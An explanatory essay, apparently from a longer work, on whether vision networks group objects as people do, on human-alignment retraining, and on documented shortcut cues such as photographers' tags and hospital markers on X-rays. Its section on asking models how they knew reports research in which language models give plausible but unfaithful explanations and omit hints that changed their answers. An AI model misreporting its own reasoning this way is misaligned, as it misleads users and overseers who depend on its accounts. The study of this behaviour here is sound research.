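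Their other tests suggest that agreement with people is not a single ability. The models that agreed best with people about objects were often not the ones that agreed best about colours. In a test on silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models identified more objects correctly than the people did, but only four of those matched people in which silhouettes they got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to people on this measure.

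The dimensions that networks have in common also seem to match people's judgements better than less common ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 vision networks and split each network's dimensions into two halves by how often they recurred in the other networks. The more common half predicted 42% of people's choices, and the less common half predicted 37%.

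### The same choice for different reasons

Suppose a network is shown photographs of a baseball, a bat and an orange, and picks the orange as the odd one out, as most people would. It might do so because it represents the ball and the bat as parts of one game, but it might also do so because the orange is the only brightly coloured object, or because the other two photographs both have grass in them. The main objection to using similarity judgements as evidence of shared concepts is that a network can make the same judgements as people for different reasons, and there is good evidence that this happens in real networks.

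Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for the properties behind the choices. They used 4.7 million human choices and generated 20 million more from VGG-16, an older classifier trained on ImageNet. For each set, they fitted a model that scores every object at zero or more on a small number of dimensions and predicts the odd one out from these scores. The model had 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's.

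Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing which dimensions came from people. They judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. They judged the network's to be more often about appearance, such as being round or green, or about both meaning and appearance. CLIP, which learned from captions, also leaned towards appearance, but less strongly.

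Many of the network's dimensions still looked like human ones, and the usual checks supported this. Heatmaps highlighted sensible parts of the pictures, and artificial pictures designed to score highly on a dimension fitted its name. The differences appeared only when the researchers looked for pictures that scored highly on one system's dimension and low on the other's. Some animals scored highly on the human "animal" dimension but very low on the network's version. Cages and mesh scored highly on the network's version, perhaps because animals often appear behind them in photographs. A dimension for string also included things that were not string, possibly because they were thin and curvy.

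The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to find out which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out but relied on very different dimensions.

A common overall measure, representational similarity analysis, would not reveal this. It lists the similarity of every pair of objects for people and for the network, then calculates the correlation between the lists. Suppose the similarities for people are 0.9 for the baseball and the bat, 0.3 for the baseball and the orange, and 0.1 for the bat and the orange. The invented network's similarities for the same pairs were 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.5, even though the network picked the wrong odd one out. For VGG-16 and people, the correlation between similarities was 0.55, which doesn't show whether they differ on animals, on string,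 or slightly on everything.

The dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' study come from a model fitted to choices, so they may not be the ones people had in mind. People may also rely on appearance when they recognise an object quickly and on meaning when they have time to compare three objects. In that case, the classifier would recognise objects more as people do than the study suggests.

How much a similarity test can tell us about a network's concept of the Red Sox depends on the pictures. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out of three photographs from 2013: Jonny Gomes with his beard, his clean-shaven teammate Koji Uehara, and a bearded player from another team. A fan who groups them by team would pick the opposing player. A network that relied on beards would pick Uehara, so the test could expose that shortcut. But a network that relied on the cap logo would agree with the fan,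 whether or not it represented anything else about the team, so agreement is less informative than disagreement. Photographs of the players in street clothes would remove the logo, but the network could then use their faces.

### Whose judgements, and in what context?

Similarity also depends on the purpose of the comparison. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that there is no single respect in which things are alike, and the psychologist Amos Tversky argued a few years later that similarity judgements change with context.

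Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of context in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used judgements in which people had chosen, from eight pictures, the two most like a central picture, and treated the central picture as the context for an odd-one-out choice among three pictures. In one example, the central picture shows a deer, and the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. People paired the horse and cart with the dog and left out the canoe. A model that ignored the context paired the horse and cart with the canoe, presumably because carts and canoes are both vehicles.

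Born and colleagues then let the context picture change how much weight each combination of activations received. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%. The improvement also shows a weakness in the simpler calculation, which gives any two pictures a fixed similarity. Next to a photograph of a catcher's mitt, most people would pair the baseball with the bat, but next to a globe they might well pair it with the orange.

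Similarity judgements also depend on what people know. A Boston fan might group Gomes with Uehara, while a visitor who had never watched baseball might group him with the other bearded man. The visitor's answer would match that of a network relying on beards, so whether the network counts as human-like depends on which person we ask. THINGS combines the choices of thousands of people, and a choice that is common overall may be rare within a particular group. Averaging can also hide any systematic differences between cultures.

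### Retraining networks to follow human categories

If networks group things differently from people, researchers can train them on people's judgements. Google DeepMind published an attempt at this in *Nature* in November 2025. An earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), argues that vision networks represent fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as that between animals and plants.

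Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models they tested picked the cat, because the models gave more weight to features like the background's colour and texture.

THINGS has too few images to retrain a large network directly. The network would fit those images closely and lose many of its other abilities. The researchers got around this in three steps:

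1. They took a strong vision network, froze its weights, and fitted an adjustment to its activations so that its similarities matched the human choices in THINGS. This "teacher" scored 61.7%.
2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups. They then drew millions of sets of three, always with two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to pair each two.
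3. They retrained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

For each set of three, the third step lowers the sum over the three possible pairs of

*p* × log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair and *q* is the student's. The sum is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives the baseball and the bat 0.7, the baseball and the orange 0.25, and the bat and the orange 0.05. The student learns to pair the baseball with the bat, and also that pairing it with the orange would be the next best choice. A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values.

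The researchers tested the student networks against new judgements from 473 people. On sets drawn from very different categories, the original networks matched the most common human answer between 36% and 57% of the time. After retraining, they matched it between 66% and 69% of the time, more often than a typical person matched the majority of the others (62%). On fine distinctions within a category, most networks scored between 46% and 58% before retraining and between 59% and 63% after, still a little below people's 66%.

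Retraining also changed the networks' internal groupings. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them with other animals. The student networks also became more uncertain about the choices that took people longer.

These changes made the networks more useful for other tasks. With one labelled example of each category, the networks' accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. These gains are the best evidence that the training does more than teach a network to imitate people's answers, since imitation alone would not obviously help with new categories. They show that some of what the networks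 learned from people carries over to other tasks, but not that the networks now have the same concepts as people.

The method has several weaknesses. The teacher model only approximates human judgement, and the student models learn its mistakes. The researchers built an emphasis on broad categories into the data by using two pictures from one group and one from another in every training example. They also ignored context and differences between people, and they point out that human judgements contain errors that engineers may not want to copy.

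The effect of this retraining on a Red Sox classifier is hard to predict. Retraining would probably move ballplayers closer to other people and further from ballparks, which should make the classifier less likely to rely on the stadium wall. It might also move the Red Sox and the Yankees closer together, because a hierarchy of everyday categories groups them all as baseball players. But one student model became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pets from a single example of each kind, so this sort of retraining need not make fine distinctions harder.

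E and colleagues tried to teach models the reasons for people's choices as well as the choices. For each set of three, they calculated which of 66 human dimensions had most influenced the choice, and had a language model write an explanation based on that dimension. Training on these explanations raised Qwen3-VL's score to between 56% and 57%, and another model with public weights reached 59%. Telling an untrained model the relevant dimension lowered its score from 53% to 49%. The explanations came from a calculation and a language model, not from the people who made the choices, so a model could learn to write them without choosing for the same reasons as people.

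### Concept frustration

A list of human concepts may also leave out something that a network uses. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the missing concept makes the known ones appear to contradict each other.

Their example is a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat, and so expects that moving closer to the North Pole always means moving further from the South Pole. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The traveller can't make sense of this with only the two distances, and needs the concept of depth.

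More formally, take two human concepts and a feature that the network learned without labels. Let *Z* be the similarity between the two concepts as a model represents them, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the similarity of each concept to the learned feature. All three numbers can be negative. The concepts are frustrated if

*Z* × *S*₁ × *S*₂ < 0

In an invented baseball example, the concepts are "beard" and "Yankees cap". *Z* is negative because the club banned beards. Suppose the network has also learned a feature for close-up portraits, in which both beards and caps are easier to detect. Then *S*₁ and *S*₂ are positive, and the product of all three is negative. An engineer who knew only about beards and caps would find that something in the network made two supposedly opposite cues more likely at the same time. Adding "close-up" to the list of concepts would explain why.

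The usual measure of similarity between directions in a network did not reliably detect frustration. Parisini and colleagues instead gave more weight to directions that strongly affect the answer when the network is uncertain. In simulations of the traveller's problem, this weighted measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while the usual measure did not distinguish the two.

The researchers also measured frustration on real data, using models that must reach their answer through a list of human concepts. One model detected sarcasm in headlines from positive and negative sentiment, without a concept for how strong the sentiment was. Another distinguished gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, without a concept for a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced the frustration in both models. The evidence is fairly weak, because both results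 were only just statistically significant and the researchers already knew which concept to add. Finding a missing concept that nobody had thought of would be a harder test.

In artificial data, frustration made the models restricted to human concepts less accurate but did not affect an unrestricted network. So the problem is more an incomplete list of concepts than a permanent conflict between human and machine categories. But if the missing concept has no name, someone will have to learn it before adding it to the list, as the chess grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

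### Predicting a baseball classifier

Engineers and users often have to guess a network's categories from its successes and mistakes. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested how well people do this with a classifier that labelled photographs as about baseball or not. Most of the photographs that were not about baseball showed other sports, such as soccer, basketball and lacrosse. A network trained on ImageNet turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a large set of decision trees then used those numbers to choose the label. The classifier was more than 90% accurate overall.

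The 149 participants, most of whom had no experience with image classifiers, each looked at 60 photographs in three rounds of 20. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball and predicted what the classifier would answer. They then learned its answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about exactly 14 in each round, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would score 14 out of 20.

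One group saw only the photographs. In the second and third rounds, the other group also saw the four pictures closest to each photograph on a map of the network's activations.

| Round | Photograph only | With similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

People who saw only the photographs never did as well, on average, as they would have by assuming that the classifier was always right. They expected mistakes but could not tell where they would be. People who also saw similar pictures did better, but finished only slightly above 14. Their predictions improved when most of the similar pictures matched the classifier's answer and got worse when few did, so many of them may have just copied the label that those pictures suggested.

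The participants' comments suggest that they began with human categories. They mentioned equipment, players, the field and poses, or said that a picture was obviously about baseball. One of the better predictors at first expected the classifier to use bats and gloves, but later decided that fields and uniforms mattered more. The researchers did not check whether this was true. One of the worse predictors wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion".

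The task was deliberately hard, because the classifier was wrong about 30% of the chosen photographs and the similar pictures often came from the wrong category. People might do better with ordinary photographs or more practice. Still, these participants knew what baseball was and got feedback after every answer, yet could not work out the classifier's categories. It would probably be harder to guess that a team classifier relies on beards, unless the similar pictures happened to show bearded men from several teams.

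The similar pictures also made people less accurate at classifying the photographs. The group that saw them classified 98.9% of the photographs correctly in the first round, before the similar pictures appeared. With the similar pictures on the screen, this fell to 92.4% in the second round and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, 99% of the people who saw it alone classified it correctly, but only 56% of those who saw it with the similar pictures did. A researcher who wants to use human judgements as a standard for a network should therefore collect them before showing anyone how the network groups the pictures.

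## Evidence from systems in use and from their own explanations

In the experiment with the baseball classifier, people who were told its answer every time still could not work out what it relied on. So it is not surprising that a shortcut can go unnoticed for years in pictures that many researchers use. Two of the best-documented cases are a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag and pneumonia detectors that recognised which hospital the pictures came from. These were research systems, not products, but the cues were already in the pictures and nobody had planted them.

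### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

PASCAL VOC is a public collection of photographs for comparing image classifiers. Its 2007 version has 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, including "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from the website Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had a copyright mark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found these marks, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade, at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

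Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) discovered the tag when they compared a deep network with an older classifier, the Fisher vector model, in *Analyzing Classifiers*. The older model has no deep layers and instead collects statistics about small patches of a picture and adds them up into a score. The two did about equally well on horses, with 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model on a measure that rewards ranking horse pictures above the rest.

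To find out which parts of a picture mattered, Bach and colleagues took the model's score for "horse" and passed it back towards the pixels, one layer at a time. Each input *i* receives a share of the relevance *R* of every unit *j* that it feeds:

*R*ᵢ = sum over *j* of (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what the input contributed to the unit, and *z*ⱼ is the total of all contributions to that unit. If a unit's relevance is 8, and the corner of a picture contributed 3 to it and the horse's head contributed 1, the corner gets 6 and the head gets 2. Colouring the pixels by their final shares produces a heatmap.

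The deep network's heatmap covered the horse, while the Fisher vector model's covered the bottom left corner, where the tag was. After Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's answer hardly changed. The researchers also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector model detected a horse.

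So this well-known example is not a deep network's mistake, but the deep network did have its own shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the engineers filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

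They tested the horse tag on individual pictures, so they didn't measure how far accuracy would fall on a whole collection without tags. The tag can't explain most of the Fisher vector model's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have one. The same sorting program showed that the model also used horses with riders and the hurdles at riding competitions, which are a cue much like the stadium wall in the Red Sox example.

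Later deep networks learned similar cues. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to pick out horses as unusual among ordinary photographs, and the network's heatmaps highlighted the tags, as well as bars, grids and fences. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner.

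They measured the effect of logos by training a simple classifier on CLIP's activations to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Adding a logo to every photograph lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two networks that had learned without captions lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that matching pictures with text had taught CLIP to give writing too much weight. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the photographs with logos rose to 85.0%. Like covering logos, this change could make a baseball classifier less accurate.

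### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two systems.

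Each network's score is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

A program could achieve most of the 0.931 score using only the hospital each X-ray came from. Reportedly, about 92% of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, it correctly orders about 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs containing one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing on those adds about 12 points. The total is 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a program.

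A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Most regions of an NIH X-ray were also sufficient on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have been enough. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays from the wards and the emergency department every time. The researchers later discovered that the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

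A network can detect the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues also varied how much the hospital revealed. They built training sets that all had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
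| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did elsewhere. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a cue, just as a classifier trained on the 2013 Boston and New York teams could use beards.

The network was apparently no worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana than at Mount Sinai or NIH, even though its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The 0.931 overstated its ability because knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped it score higher. On X-rays from a single hospital, where that knowledge is no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana score is also uncertain, because only 39 X-rays there had a pneumonia label.

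### Later X-ray systems

Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs didn't solve the problem, because the networks in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* could still use differences between the data sources.

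Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy was 88.6% overall, but 75.2% on the more varied of the two data sources. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of that source's negative X-rays, though the test included only 25 of them. PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because the images had writing on them.

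Chest drains create another kind of shortcut. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on drains will find patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and medical text. We can't conclude that MedCLIP is better in this respect, because the set-ups differed and some of the drain labels were wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe checking five X-rays by eye, and in three of them they could see a drain although the X-ray was labelled as having none.

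*RoentMod* (2025) tried to remove shortcuts by training a model on X-rays that a program had edited to add one disease at a time. This corrected most of the shortcuts, but the model still reported pneumonia too often when the program had added a lung mass. It also tended to miss one disease when another was present, probably because it had learned from the edited X-rays that diseases occur one at a time.

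*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports on two networks trained at NIH and tested at Stanford and in Hanoi. On the diseases shared by NIH and Stanford, the better network's average ranking score fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On those shared by NIH and Hanoi, its score rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate.

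But a hospital needs a yes or no, which depends on a threshold. With the threshold set at NIH, the network detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs there. At Stanford it detected only one of 121 cases, although it still ranked those X-rays well, because the scores had shifted and almost none reached the threshold. The study doesn't show that tokens or scanners caused the shift. A hospital could partly correct for it by setting a new threshold.

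Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps could warn doctors about individual mistakes. For each prediction, they divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers, a ratio one would expect to be lower when the network is wrong. If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80% of the heat, the ratio is 1.6. At NIH, the ratio was no better than a coin toss at separating the better network's correct reports of disease from its wrong ones. Adding it to the network's own confidence did not help noticeably at any hospital.

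This does not contradict the discovery of the horse tag, because there the heatmaps of many pictures highlighted the same odd place, and the researchers could remove the tag to check. Even a heatmap that covers the lungs can't show whether the network responded to disease or to the texture that a scanner leaves there.

### Naming a team when the logo is hidden

A current vision-language model can read a shirt and recall a roster, so it might make fewer of these mistakes with baseball teams, but published tests of this are hard to find. The altered-logo tests described earlier had models count stripes rather than name teams, and Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to photographs instead of hiding one.

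A suitable test would be easy to run. An experimenter would ask a model to name the team in several hundred ordinary photographs, then ask again after covering the cap logo, then the shirt lettering as well, and then the ballpark too. The photographs would have to be new, because the model may have seen well-known ones in training with captions naming the team, and could recognise the photograph rather than the team. The model should also be allowed to answer that it can't tell. If it still confidently named the Red Sox with all these cues covered, it would be using something else, and the experimenter could check whether it was less accurate for players without beards.

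Without such a test, we have only examples. The "workbears.com" question from the first section comes from *μCRASP* (Dutta and Aditya, 2026). It refers to "the team whose website address appears in the background", so the model can learn from the question that the address belongs to a team. Teams often take their mascots from their names, so "bear" is a sound inference if the address does belong to a team.

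The question's assumption is the doubtful part. The compressed model described the writing as part of an advertisement, and most companies that advertise at a ballpark are not baseball teams. A careful person might have pointed this out before answering.

In another of their examples, the question is which American city a street is in. The reference answer is New York, because "New York City Bus" is written on the back of a bus. This also relies on writing in the background, but city buses normally stay in their own city, so the same reasoning would work in most other photographs. An advertiser's address on the wall has no such connection with the team on the field, so the model would be taking a shortcut if it used the address to identify the players' team.

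An experimenter could test whether the model relies on the advertisement by asking for the mascot of the team that is batting, then changing the address in the advertisement to "worktigers.com" and asking again. If the answer changed from a bear to a tiger while the uniforms stayed the same, the model would be relying on the advertisement.

### Asking the model how it knew

A simpler approach is to ask the model why it gave its answer. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model might label a photograph "Red Sox" because of the beards, but explain that it recognised the "B" on the cap. That explanation would be false even if the label were correct and the cap did have a "B" on it.

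There is good reason to expect this kind of error, because a language model learns to write explanations largely from text by people, and people say that they recognise teams by their caps and shirts. The model is therefore likely to give "the logo on the cap" as its explanation whichever cue it used.

The mascot example also shows how easily a test can reward an explanation for sounding plausible. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reference reasoning, and another model scored the logic of each explanation against it. A high score means the explanation resembles what GPT-4o would write, which is not evidence of how the model reached its answer. In one of the compressed models, the average score for reasoning about physical properties fell only from 8.9 to 8.1 out of 10, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 86% to 25%. Some of that drop came from correct answers that weren't worded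 as expected, but sensible reasoning didn't guarantee the expected answer.

Researchers test faithfulness directly by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures matter less than the method.

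Models may be even less likely to mention cues in images when they explain their answers. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found that models rarely mentioned subtle cues in an image, and mentioned cues in the question's text more often.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that many of these hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When using the hint took complicated working, the models almost always wrote the working out. On this view, written reasoning is a good source of evidence about tasks that a model can't do without it.

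That seems right, but it doesn't help much with the Red Sox. A model can probably recognise a team without writing out any steps, so this is the sort of task where it can most easily invent an explanation. The defence would apply better if the model had to identify which game a photograph shows by working out the date from the players and the scoreboard.

The hint experiment is easy to adapt to beards. Suppose an experimenter adds beards to 200 photographs of clean-shaven players, and the model's answer changes to "Red Sox" for 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 explanations mention beards, the model has reported the cue in 25% of those cases. The experimenter should also make a similar edit that adds no beard, because some answers might change after any edit. An engineer with access to the model's activations could also check the explanations by turning down its beard feature.

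Even an unfaithful explanation can suggest what to test. If a model's explanation is that it recognised the cap, the experimenter can cover the cap and ask again. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need the cap, but the explanation could still be true, since the model might have used the cap the first time and the ballpark the second.

Explanations are a riskier safeguard for people who can't run such checks. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing explanations to clinicians did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

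### Reported failures are a selected sample

Researchers found cues like a photographer's tag, a blue strip at the edge of a picture and a metal token by examining existing pictures, and could then run experiments on them. No experimenter would have thought to include these in a cue-conflict test beforehand. Similarly, someone who looked through the misclassified Red Sox photographs from 2014 might notice that the players had shaved, even if nobody had thought of beards before.

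We can't use the reported cases to estimate how often networks rely on shortcuts. Researchers are more likely to write about a horse detector that relies on a copyright tag than one that relies on the horse, and within a study they choose their most striking pictures as illustrations. On the other hand, the horse tag went unnoticed for almost a decade in a popular image collection, so there are probably many shortcuts that nobody has found. These two biases work in opposite directions, and we don't know which is larger.

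Studies that report every comparison are more useful for this purpose. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, and found a clear drop in performance in three. Chapagai and colleagues found that the average ranking score fell at one new hospital and rose at the other. These comparisons are too few to establish a general rate, and they concern X-rays. To estimate a rate for team photographs, someone would have to choose the classifiers and teams before knowing which ones fail, then publish all the results.
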